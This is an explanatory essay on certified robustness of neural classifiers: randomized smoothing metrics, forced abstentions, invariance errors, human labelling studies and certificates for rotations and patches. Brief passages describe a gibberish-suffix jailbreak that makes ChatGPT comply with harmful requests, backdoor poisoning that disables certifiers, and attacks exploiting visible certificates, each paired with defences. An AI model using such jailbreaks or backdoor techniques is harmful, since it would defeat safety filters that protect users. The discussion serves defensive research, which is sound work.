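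Certified accuracy is a property of one trained network, so developers who retrain it have to measure again. They also cannot always rely on picking the best seed. The seed experiment split the 100 inputs into halves and compared each network's results on the two. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97, so a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. On the Mars photographs, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, so much of a network's apparent advantage depended on which photographs were in the test.

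### Why an average radius misleads

Many papers on randomized smoothing instead summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, which is the mean of the certified radii over the test set, counting zero for every input the classifier gets wrong. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a classifier which always returns the same class can reach an arbitrarily high average if the certifier draws enough noisy copies of each input. Every copy votes for the same class, so each extra copy raises the lower bound on the winning probability and hence the radius.

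They compare two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes, with σ = 1. The first always returns the same class, so it is right on half the inputs. The second is right on every input, and 90% of its votes on noisy copies of an input agree. With 50 noisy copies per input, the constant classifier has the higher average radius, 0.565 against 0.544. It falls slightly behind with 100 copies but leads with 200 or more. At the usual 100,000 copies, its average is about 1.9, while the second classifier's cannot exceed 1.28. Certified accuracy at ε = 1 correctly ranks the second classifier higher, at 100% against 50%.

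The radius also grows far more with progress on easy inputs than on hard ones. Raising the winning probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius. To gain as much on a misclassified input, a developer would have to raise the true class's probability to about 0.76. Sun and colleagues found that the training methods with the best average radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet did worse on hard inputs than simple training with added noise. They then deliberately removed hard images from the training set, gave more weight to easy ones, and obtained the highest average radius yet on CIFAR-10. As they point out, a face recognition model could have a high average radius while failing persistently on some people's faces.

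They recommend publishing how the winning probability is distributed over the test set. Anyone can then use that distribution to calculate certified accuracy at the radius an application needs. For example, with noise level σ = 0.5 and radius ε = 0.5, an input counts toward certified accuracy if the true class wins at least 84% of the noisy votes.

### From the average to one answer

Suppose a system receives 1,000 unaltered inputs. It certifies its answers to 750 of them, of which 700 are right and 50 are wrong, and fails to certify the other 250. Certified accuracy is 70%. If the system returns only certified answers, 50 of the 750, or 6.7%, are wrong.

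Certified accuracy doesn't determine the error rate among certified answers. If a classifier is tested on 1,000 inputs, and 700 of its answers are certified and right while the other 300 are uncertified, it scores 70% and none of its certified answers are wrong. It also scores 70% if all 1,000 answers are certified and 300 are wrong, but then the error rate among certified answers is 30%. A user who receives a certified answer cares about this rate, which developers can estimate from the same test results. Methods such as conformal prediction are designed to control error rates directly.

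The 6.7% is an average, and the figure may be much higher for some kinds of input. It also describes inputs that nobody has attacked.

### What a certificate shows about an input that may have been attacked

Mangal and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.4) that if a system tries to certify each input and answers only when certification succeeds, no input it answers is an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues maintain that certificates give no information about whether an input has been attacked. Both statements are correct, because being an adversarial example is different from having been attacked.

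The theorem assumes that the attacker can move an input by at most ε. If the input that arrives has a certificate with radius ε, that certificate also covers the original input, so the attacker has not changed the answer, and in this sense the input is not an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant against such an attacker, but they object that this does not show that the prediction is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. An operator also cannot tell from the input that arrives whether the attacker stayed within ε.

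The previous section's example on a line shows both ways a certified answer can be wrong. The true label is positive above 0, but the classifier returns positive only above 0.3. Suppose the system certifies arriving inputs with ε = 0.2 and receives 0.1. The classifier wrongly returns negative, and that answer passes the check.

- The original may have been 0.2. The attacker then moved it by 0.1, within the limit, and changed nothing, because the classifier labels 0.2 negative too.
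- The original may have been 0.5, which the classifier labels correctly. The attacker then moved it by 0.4, twice the limit, and the theorem doesn't apply.

An attacker who can change an input by at most 0.2 could move 0.5 only as far as 0.3. The classifier labels 0.3 negative, but its prediction changes just above 0.3, so certification would fail and the system would abstain.

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images by more than the certified radius in ways that people barely notice, such as smooth changes in brightness. For every image on which the smoothed classifiers did not abstain, the less restricted version of their attack found an altered image that received both a wrong label and a certificate. They stress that the certificates were still technically correct, because each one ruled out a different prediction only within its radius.

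The size of the radius was not a reliable warning either. On CIFAR-10, attacked images had a larger mean certified radius than natural images at every noise level tested. At σ = 0.5, for example, the means were 0.65 and 0.47. A system that placed more trust in larger radii would therefore have favoured the attacked images. On ImageNet, the means were almost equal at σ = 0.25, but attacked images had the smaller mean at σ = 0.5 (0.38, against 0.61 for natural images) and at σ = 1 (0.64, against 1.04). Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet image because trying all 999 would have taken too much computation, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. Their results support the view of Cullen and colleagues that a small radius is at best a rough sign of an attack.

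Certificates can also help an attacker who can see them. No successful attack exists within the certified radius, so the attacker can search more efficiently by skipping that region. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built an attack on this principle in *Et Tu Certifications*. They report that it found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median size of the change by more than 10%. Smaller changes are harder to detect. On ImageNet, the attack made smaller changes than a standard one but succeeded less often.

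None of these attacks broke a certificate, because all the successful changes lay outside the certified radius. Defenders can run the same attack to see how far a certified radius falls short of the true distance to a different prediction. Cullen and colleagues conclude that operators should keep certificates and class probabilities confidential. Keeping them confidential is possible when only the operator uses them, but harder if the system must show users a certificate with each answer. Even a visible abstention reveals that the radius at that input is below the system's threshold.

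### Forced abstention

Certified accuracy at ε is measured on original test inputs, but a system that certifies inputs as they arrive may have to certify altered ones. An attacker can move an input that is certifiable at ε towards the edge of the ball of radius ε around it. A ball of the same radius around the altered input may include points with a different prediction. If it does, the check fails and the system abstains, which certified accuracy at ε does not reflect.

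To rule out a forced abstention, the original input needs a certified radius of at least 2ε. The ball of radius ε around any altered input within ε of the original then lies inside the certified ball, and both interval propagation and Lipschitz bounds will certify the altered input. Randomized smoothing will too, if we ignore sampling error. When the original's radius is between ε and 2ε, the attacker may be able to force an abstention but cannot change the predicted class.

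The CIFAR-10 results of Hu and colleagues show how much this can weaken the guarantee. Their best network had a certified accuracy of 81.7% at 36/255 and 68.6% at 72/255. If the true label is constant within the certified radius of each image and the network always answers, the network will be right on at least 81.7% of such images against any attacker limited to 36/255. If the system answers only after a successful check at 36/255, the guaranteed share of right answers falls to 68.6%. For the remaining 13.1% of images, an attacker may be able to replace a right answer with an abstention.

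Forced abstentions also change the error rate among the remaining answers. In the example with 1,000 inputs, suppose an attacker forces abstention on half of the 700 certified right answers and changes nothing else. The system then gives 350 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so its error rate rises from 6.7% to 12.5% even though no prediction has changed.

An attacker with access to the training process can cause many more abstentions. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies networks with a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a particular mark on the input. The networks behaved normally during evaluation, when the mark was absent, but the certifier failed on most inputs that carried it. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of certifiable predictions by up to 95 percentage points, and existing backdoor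 defences made little difference.

The damage depends on what the system does when it abstains. If 250 of every 1,000 inputs normally go to human reviewers, an attack that makes nearly every check fail sends them almost four times as many. The operator has to accept delays, pay for more reviewers or use a cruder automatic method. Lorenz and colleagues note that certifying only on a test set, before deployment, doesn't solve this, because the test inputs don't contain the mark and the measured figure no longer applies when it appears. Certifying each input as it arrives avoids that false confidence but lets an attacker force the system to abstain.

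### Security theatre or partial protection?

Cullen and colleagues warn that certified guarantees may currently provide more "security theater" than security. Words such as "guarantee" and "certified" suggest protection against attacks in general, and a company that believes this may see no need for other safeguards. They accept that even incomplete protection improves security, but expect misunderstanding and complacency to outweigh that benefit.

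They don't support that expectation with measurements of how users of certified models behave. Their closest evidence comes from early research on how people understand differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what published results reveal about any individual. Misunderstanding is still plausible, since *Breaking certified defenses* showed that a wrong answer can carry a large certificate. But misleading descriptions don't invalidate the lower limit on accuracy, which holds even against attacks not yet invented. Mangal and colleagues value certification for this reason, because stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences without proofs.

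The protection has a price in ordinary accuracy, and whether it is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. The results of Melis and colleagues allow a rough calculation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their certified network is right on 53.7% of unaltered images and, if the true labels are constant in the balls, on at least 35.8% under any attack within the limit. Its uncertified teacher is right on 73.6% of unaltered images. Suppose, as the worst case for the teacher, that every attack on it succeeds. If attackers alter a share q of the images, the certified network is sure to be more accurate overall when

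53.7(1 − q) + 35.8q > 73.6(1 − q),

which requires q to be above about 36%. At 2/255 the same calculation gives 13%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, where certified training costs only 0.6 points of ordinary accuracy, it gives 0.6%.

The worst case for the teacher is harsh, since at 8/255 it withstood known attacks on 42.0% of images, more than the certified network did. Against those attacks, the teacher is the better choice at every q. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. An attacker can choose which input to alter and when, so one wrong answer about a stop sign may matter more than many wrong answers about ordinary photographs. Where attacks are rare but very harmful, a certified network may be the better choice despite its lower accuracy, even at values of q well below these thresholds.

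## What if the true label changes inside the certified ball?

If the classifier is right at x, the certificate guarantees that it is wrong wherever in the ball the true label differs. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) deliberately produced such mistakes in networks including a certified one.

An invariance error occurs when a change to the input alters the true label but the classifier's prediction stays the same. In a sensitivity error, the prediction changes but the true label does not. A certificate rules out sensitivity errors within its radius, but not invariance errors. Tramèr and colleagues count an invariance error only if the altered input has a recognisable new label, so a digit smeared until it is illegible does not qualify.

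The quantity ε*(x) is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the true label of x. In the earlier example on a line, the true label changes at 0, so ε*(−0.2) = 0.2.

### Too small and too large at once

If the certified radius is below ε*(x), the ball contains no invariance errors, but the certificate does not cover harmless changes larger than the radius. If the radius is above ε*(x), the ball contains an input that the classifier must get wrong. For some inputs, every radius has at least one of these faults, because a norm does not measure how much a change matters to a person.

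Tramèr and colleagues show how the true label can change using an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Pasting a pineapple over the bird changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size, spread over the whole image, is imperceptible. A classifier that labels the original correctly and is constant within a radius of 19 must also label the pineapple a goldfinch, while one with a smaller certified radius has no guarantee against the noise. Certified ImageNet classifiers have radii of about 1, so for images like this one the practical problem is still that the guarantee doesn't extend to the noise. When the object is small, a smaller ℓ2 change is enough to cover it, so the true label can change within a smaller radius.

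Testing only for sensitivity errors can miss a fault. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier that predicts which of two spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point with 500 coordinates lies on. The classifier ignores ten of the coordinates but still scores nearly 100% on test data. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, so the classifier still labels it "inner". Sensitivity attacks on the inner sphere find no errors.

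### What people saw in altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks withstood large perturbations. Their automated attack applies small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size to training images of other digits, and looks for a result close to the test digit. It then moves the test digit towards that image as far as ε allows. The attack does not use a classifier at any point. They ran it on 100 random test images per norm, and one of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

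Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original. The ℓ0 attack limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes, and its successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

| Altered images | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|
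| None (unaltered digits) | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The jump between the two sets of hand-made images probably comes from the contrast between old and new strokes. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so at ε = 0.3 an editor can dim a white stroke to 0.7 and paint a new one at 0.3, and the old stroke still stands out. At ε = 0.4, the two strokes have brightness 0.6 and 0.4 and look much more alike.

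They tested the altered images on a network that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019, with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. The network gave 96% of the automated images at that distance their original label. Its labels matched the people's on 63% of those images (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the hand-made images.

These agreement rates depend very little on the network. A classifier that kept the original label on every image would agree with people only on the images they did not relabel, which make up 63% of one set and 12% of the other. Any network with valid certificates for these images would do about as badly.

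The human labels also give an upper bound on accuracy under attack. If 87% of test images have a correct certified prediction and a skilled editor can change the true label of 88%, at least 75% of images are in both groups. An attacker can change the true label of those images while the network's prediction stays the same, so its accuracy is at most about 25%. At ε = 0.3, Melis and colleagues' 94.0% certified accuracy and the 26% rate of hand-made label changes give an upper bound of about 80%. The hand-made sets are small, so both bounds could be off by ten points or more, but they are well below the certified accuracies. Mangal and colleagues' theorem guarantees that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack only if true labels stay constant in the ball.

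Tramèr and colleagues also tested networks without certificates. For each attack, they kept only the images that people had relabelled and counted how often each network gave the new label.

| Network | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained on ℓ∞ attacks at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained on ℓ2 attacks at 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| ℓ0-Sparse | 38% | 19% | 27% |
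| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Each percentage comes from a few dozen images, so small differences mean little, but the undefended network did best in every column. Several defences also faced larger changes than their designers intended, or changes under another norm. The comparison is fair for Binary-ABS, which kept the original label on 60% of images under standard attacks at 0.4. Binary-ABS turns every pixel black or white before classifying. Jacobsen and colleagues explain that this rounding removes most changes below 0.5, so the model resists standard attacks but also misses changes that turn a one into a four.

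In another experiment, they trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks with limits from 0 to 0.4. The higher the limit, the less often the network agreed with people on relabelled images. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended one. A certificate at 0.1 cannot force an error at 0.3, so the lower agreement must come from what the networks learned. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement, though not to the level of the undefended network.

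### Could a better distance solve the problem?

One alternative to a norm is a distance that better matches human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. They state in Lemma 4 that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

An aligned distance can be used to build a perfect classifier from one labelled example of each class. The classifier gives each new input the label of the nearest example, which must be right because the example from the correct class is closer than all the others. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise.

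The argument holds with a small repair, because inputs that show nothing recognisable need an example of their own. But certification requires a much weaker condition than alignment. For example, if the true label of a number is positive above 0 and negative otherwise, the input 1 shares its label with 10, which is 9 away, but not with −0.5, which is only 1.5 away. Ordinary distance is not aligned even in this trivial problem, yet ε*(1) is 1, and a ball around 1 with any smaller radius contains only positive numbers.

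A developer needs only a lower bound on ε*(x) to avoid invariance errors, and the lemma does not show that such bounds are hard to find. It does show that there is no easy way to cover every harmless change and no harmful one, because a ball that contained all images of goldfinches and nothing else would itself be a perfect goldfinch detector.

A second network could estimate how similar two images look, but Mangal and colleagues point out that an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make certificates based on that estimate unsound. They prefer norms because norms have exact definitions. They also accept that a prediction should change when a visible change alters an image's meaning, so their disagreement with Tramèr and colleagues is mainly about which radii are safe.

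### Distances between classes

Mangal and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that the true label is constant within the ball. Their evidence is *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), in which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured how far apart differently labelled images are in four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine. All distances are in the ℓ∞ norm.

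| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a differently labelled training image | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Yang and colleagues find that, apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images, images with different labels are always more than 2ε apart. They then prove that if all inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and constant within r of every input. This classifier returns the class with the closest member. Accuracy on the data and stability around it are therefore compatible in principle.

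The theorem guarantees that its classifier returns the original input's label throughout the ball, but not that a person would agree with that label everywhere in it. The measurements cannot establish this either. If the nearest differently labelled image is 0.737 away, then ε*(x) is at most 0.737, but choosing a safe radius requires a lower bound on ε*(x).

The MNIST experiments show that the gap between the two bounds can be large. A radius of 0.3 passes the separation test because twice the radius, 0.6, is below both measured distances, yet people relabelled 21% of the automated images and 26% of the hand-made ones. Even 0.4 passes when measured from test images to training images, because 0.8 is below 0.812. The ℓ∞ norm makes digits look well separated because it records only the largest difference at any pixel, so two digits are far apart if a single pixel is white in one and black in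 the other.

A simplified version of a model from Tramèr and colleagues shows how a dataset can mislead in this way. Each input has two coordinates. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as the first in all the collected data, so the two classes are 2 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate labels all the data correctly and has a certified radius of almost 1, but moving the first coordinate by slightly more than 0.5 changes the true label. MNIST may contain features like the second coordinate. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an eight, and changes of up to 0.4 barely affect that number.

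Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish separation for the underlying distribution, and suggest that close pairs are too rare to appear in test sets. Their rarity is reassuring for natural inputs, but an attacker looks for rare cases. The radius they use for MNIST, 0.1, may well be too small to change the true label, since a new stroke could be no brighter than 0.1, but the evidence for this is how such images look to people.

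### Human labels on CIFAR-10

Researchers usually regard ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as too small to change how a person would label an image. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) treat perturbations of 8/255 as imperceptible, those of 16/255 as sometimes changing the label, and those of 32/255 as often changing it. They base this on example images rather than a labelling study.

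*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could correctly label attacked images. The study's best network, trained on attacked images, withstood AutoAttack at 8/255 on 73.71% of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The study counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, about 284 images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. The others showed no clear object.

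If people would label the remaining 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be about 90%. The study's fitted curves, which predict robustness from computation and data, also level off near 90%. The agreement is suggestive, but there were few raters and they knew the project. They also mislabelled some of the unaltered originals, so not every invalid image is due to the attack.

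The study shows that ε*(x) can be below 8/255, apparently for at least 3% of CIFAR-10 test images. It checked only images that the network got wrong, so it does not measure invariance errors. Those would be among the 7,371 images that the network still gave their original label. On the 284 deceptive images, the network followed the change that people saw, but the benchmark marked it wrong. The best certified accuracies at 8/255 are around 40%, so certified networks could still improve a great deal before those 3% of images limited them.

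*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports a similar effect. At a lecture, the audience classified two images, each altered by at most 8/255, by choosing from a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the attacked network, seeing a road where the original showed a house and a mountain where it showed the sea. This evidence is anecdotal because it covers only two images, and the short list may have influenced the answers.

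Robust training does not generally make a network categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each classified differently by two of four robust ImageNet networks, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network matched people about half the time. The average had to be half because exactly one network in each pair could agree with a given person. The results for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. Those networks matched individual people 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were not small alterations of photographs, so the result doesn't show how often labels change inside a certified ball.

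*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) went far outside the ball, changing CIFAR-10 images by an ℓ2 distance of up to 16 while the attacked network kept the right label with near-total confidence. A second network recognised only 48.5% of the most altered images, and in a pilot with five people, they too recognised fewer images than the attacked network did. Neither training on attacked images nor randomized smoothing made the attack less successful. The altered images had mostly lost their label without gaining a new one, so they fall outside Tramèr and colleagues' definition.

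### Letting the radius vary

Since ε*(x) differs between inputs, a fixed radius will be too large for some and needlessly small for others. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) constructs a problem with separated classes in which a radius slightly above a threshold makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

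One proposal is to set the radius at each training example to c times the distance to the nearest example with a different label. If c is at most 1/2, balls around examples with different labels never overlap. Take four points in a plane, with (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) in one class and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) in the other. The two left-hand points are only 0.2 apart, so a single radius for all four points can be at most 0.1 without overlap. With c = 1/2, the left-hand points get a radius of 0.1, but the right-hand points get 0.55.

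The rule again uses distances between samples, which can greatly overstate ε*(x). On MNIST, c = 1/2 would give every training image an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.737/2, or about 0.37. Even at a radius of 0.3, people relabelled a fifth of the automatically altered images. A smaller c would help, but choosing it safely requires human labels for altered images.

Addepalli and colleagues keep a large ball and let the desired label vary within it. Ordinary training at 16/255 requires the network to keep the original label throughout the ball, even when a frog now looks partly like a deer. With one standard method, this cut accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%. For the larger perturbations, their method alternates between two kinds of altered image. When the change is small by a measure of perceptual similarity, they train the network to keep its prediction. For the other kind, they train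 it to match a blend of its predictions on the original and on a more strongly altered copy. The method improved resistance to attacks at both 8/255 and 16/255, but it uses the network's own predictions in place of a person's judgement, so it cannot establish where the true label changes.

Certificates from interval propagation and Lipschitz bounds can already have a different radius at each input. Randomized smoothing needs more care if the noise level σ also varies by input. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that the usual proof assumes the same noise at x and at the attacked input, so a certificate may be invalid if the attack also changes σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* proves that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant in a ball around x. The certified radius is then the smaller of that ball's radius and the usual smoothing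 radius. These methods choose σ to certify as large a radius as the classifier allows, and they do nothing to keep that radius below ε*(x).

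## Do certified balls cover the inputs an application will meet?

Certified balls mostly do not cover the inputs an application will meet. Many changes that occur in use, such as tilting a camera or rewording a sentence, move an input far outside a small norm ball. The balls around images that developers have already checked also contain almost none of the images that arrive later. Both problems remain even if the classifier is correct at the centre of every ball and the true label never changes inside one.

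### Converting a radius from one norm to another

An attacker need not keep to the norm that the certificate uses. Cullen and colleagues work out what a certificate in one norm guarantees in another. For inputs with d coordinates, an ℓp certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓq radius of

r · min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)),

where 1/∞ counts as 0. Going from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, this is r/√d, because changing every coordinate by t produces a change of ℓ2 length t√d.

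A 224 × 224 colour image, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/388, or about 0.0026, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps of 1/255, so two different images differ by at least one step in some value. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.66/255 therefore contains no stored image except the original. The ℓ2 ball of radius 1 contains others, including any image that differs from the original by one step in up to 65,025 of its 150,528 values (43%). But an attacker who changes every value by one step moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.52, which is outside the ball.

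Converting an ℓ∞ guarantee to an ℓ2 guarantee also loses a great deal. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, about 0.03, because the attacker may put the whole change into one value.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that an attacker can negate any certificate by switching norms, but their theorem supports a weaker claim. When converted to any other norm, the certificate keeps a positive radius, though that radius may be too small to be useful. The network may also be robust well beyond that radius, although the certificate doesn't show it.

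### Changes that no small ball contains

Some everyday changes to a 224 × 224 colour image are very large when measured by a norm.

| Change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Brightening the whole image by 0.1 | 0.1 | 38.8 |
| Shifting a thin white line, 100 pixels long, sideways by one pixel on black | 1 | 24.5 |
| Turning a black patch of 32 × 32 pixels white | 1 | 55.4 |

Certified ℓ2 radii on ImageNet are about 1. A person would hardly notice the shifted line, but the shift moves the image more than twenty times that distance from the original.

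Rotation has the same effect as the shift. When an image is rotated by one degree, a point 57 pixels from the centre moves by one pixel, so a fine white detail there lands on pixels that were black. The ℓ∞ change is then 1, the largest possible, so any ℓ∞ ball around the original that contains the rotated image also contains every other image.

Text has no obvious norm. Mangal and colleagues mention attacks that flip a sentiment classifier's prediction by replacing words with synonyms, but there is no natural sense in which "film" is 0.1 away from "movie". As an alternative, Cullen and colleagues point to edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another.

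### Certifying a rotation

The rotated versions of an image are far apart in any norm, but a single number, the angle, identifies each one. Mangal and colleagues describe certificates that bound this number instead of the pixel changes. One way to build such a certificate is to cover the whole range of angles with ordinary norm balls.

1. Rotate the image to a series of evenly spaced angles.
2. Work out how far, in the ℓ2 norm, the image can move between one of these angles and the point halfway to the next.
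3. Certify every rotated copy with at least that radius, and check that all the copies receive the same class.

Suppose we want to cover every rotation from −30° to 30° of a 224 × 224 photograph in which neighbouring pixels never differ by more than 0.1. Rotation software interpolates brightness between pixels, so moving a point by s pixels changes its brightness by at most about 0.14s. The root-mean-square distance of the pixels from the centre is 91 pixels. A rotation of 0.01° moves a pixel at that distance by 0.016 pixels and changes its brightness by at most 0.0023. Over the whole image, this gives an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.88. Rotated copies with a certified radius of 1 can therefore be spaced 0.02° apart, and 3,000 of them cover the range.

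With a Lipschitz-bounded network, this takes 3,000 runs. Randomized smoothing would take nearly four days for one photograph, at the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed. Real photographs also have sharp edges, which require closer spacing. Interval propagation can follow the same plan by replacing each pixel with the range of values it takes over a narrow band of angles.

Brightness changes are much easier to cover. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1 covers a uniform change of up to 0.0026 in either direction, so 39 balls cover every uniform change between −0.1 and 0.1.

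Smoothing can also add its noise to the angle. The system classifies many copies of the image, each rotated by a random angle, and takes a vote. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10° and the winning class has at least 99% of the vote, the smoothing formula gives a radius of about 23°. But the formula assumes that rotating an image by 10° and then by 5° is the same as rotating it by 15°. This is only approximately true for a pixel image, because each rotation interpolates the pixels again. A valid certificate must account for the resulting error.

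Each of these certificates covers only the transformation its designer chose. A certificate for rotation doesn't cover a rotated image that is also brighter, unless the designer bounds the angle and the brightness together. With 3,000 angles and 39 brightness levels, that would take 117,000 balls. As with norm balls, the designer also has to choose a range in which the true label stays the same, because a large enough rotation turns a six into a nine.

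### Patches and prompts

A patch attack can change the pixels in a small region of the image by any amount, so the certificate has to limit the size of the region instead of the size of the change. One design classifies narrow vertical bands of the image separately and counts each result as a vote. Suppose a band 20 columns wide starts at each of the image's 224 columns, and bands that run off the right edge continue at the left. A patch 32 columns wide touches at most 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 bands. In the worst case, all 51 votes switch from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 102. If the leading class is ahead by more than 102 votes, no patch of that width can change the result, wherever it is and whatever it shows. This design lowers ordinary accuracy because each vote relies on less than a tenth of the image.

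Mangal and colleagues show an attack that gets ChatGPT to comply with a harmful request by adding a string of gibberish to it. A method called erase-and-check guards against such additions with a filter that labels prompts harmful or harmless. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on each version made by removing between 1 and d tokens (words or parts of words) from the end, and it blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added at most d tokens to the end, one of these versions is the original request, so erase-and-check blocks the altered prompt whenever the filter flags the original.

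If the filter flags 95 of 100 harmful requests in a test set, the system is certain to block at least 95 of them no matter what ending of up to d tokens an attacker adds. This guarantee assumes that the test requests were labelled correctly and that each request is still harmful after the addition. An added sentence asking the model to explain why it should refuse might make the request harmless. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding to it.

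The extra checks also cause false alarms. "How do I kill a frozen process?" is a harmless question, but without its last words it becomes "How do I kill a". If d is 20, the filter has 21 chances to make a mistake. With a 1% error rate and independent errors, it would block 19% of harmless prompts. Shortened versions of one prompt are similar, so the errors are not independent and the true figure would probably be lower.

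### Is norm robustness a minimum requirement?

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that norm balls leave out most of these changes. They note that the usual assumptions about attackers are too weak, because real attackers don't stay inside a norm ball, and also too strong, because real attackers often can't control every pixel. They still defend norm robustness as a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters, and as a basis for other kinds of robustness.

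The first claim holds when attackers can alter the input directly, for example by uploading an image file. An attacker who can rotate or repaint the image can also add faint noise, so a classifier that fails against faint noise is unsafe even if it withstands other changes. The claim is weaker for a camera inside a closed machine that nobody can tamper with. A classifier there may need to handle tilt and changing light, and it could do so while remaining vulnerable to noise patterns that never occur.

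Even where norm robustness is necessary, it may add little protection against other changes. Consider a classifier that labels an image "day" if its average pixel value is above 0.5 and "night" otherwise. For a 224 × 224 colour image with an average of 0.55, the nearest image with the other label is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.05 × 388 = 19.4, about twenty times the usual certified radius on ImageNet. Yet darkening every pixel by slightly more than 0.05 changes the prediction. A 32 × 32 patch can move the image by a distance of 55, but it cannot change the prediction because it covers only 2% of the image. The ℓ2 radius is therefore a poor guide to how well this classifier withstands either kind of change.

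The second claim has more support. The rotation and brightness certificates above consist of ordinary norm certificates placed side by side, so better norm certificates reduce the number needed. The patch and prompt certificates, however, rely on counting votes and deleting tokens, and don't need a norm ball around the input. Mangal and colleagues also cite findings that training for norm robustness can improve robustness to other changes. These findings are a reason to use such training, but they don't guarantee robustness to those changes. For example, Ghiasi and colleagues fooled certified classifiers with smooth changes in brightness.

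### How many new images fall inside the balls?

Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 means little to a user who doesn't know whether the ball contains every other image in the dataset or none of them. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each test image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to its closest neighbour. The closest pair was 0.33 apart, and most images were much further from their neighbours. Even a ball of radius 0.3 around a test image, which is large for a certificate, would contain no other test images.

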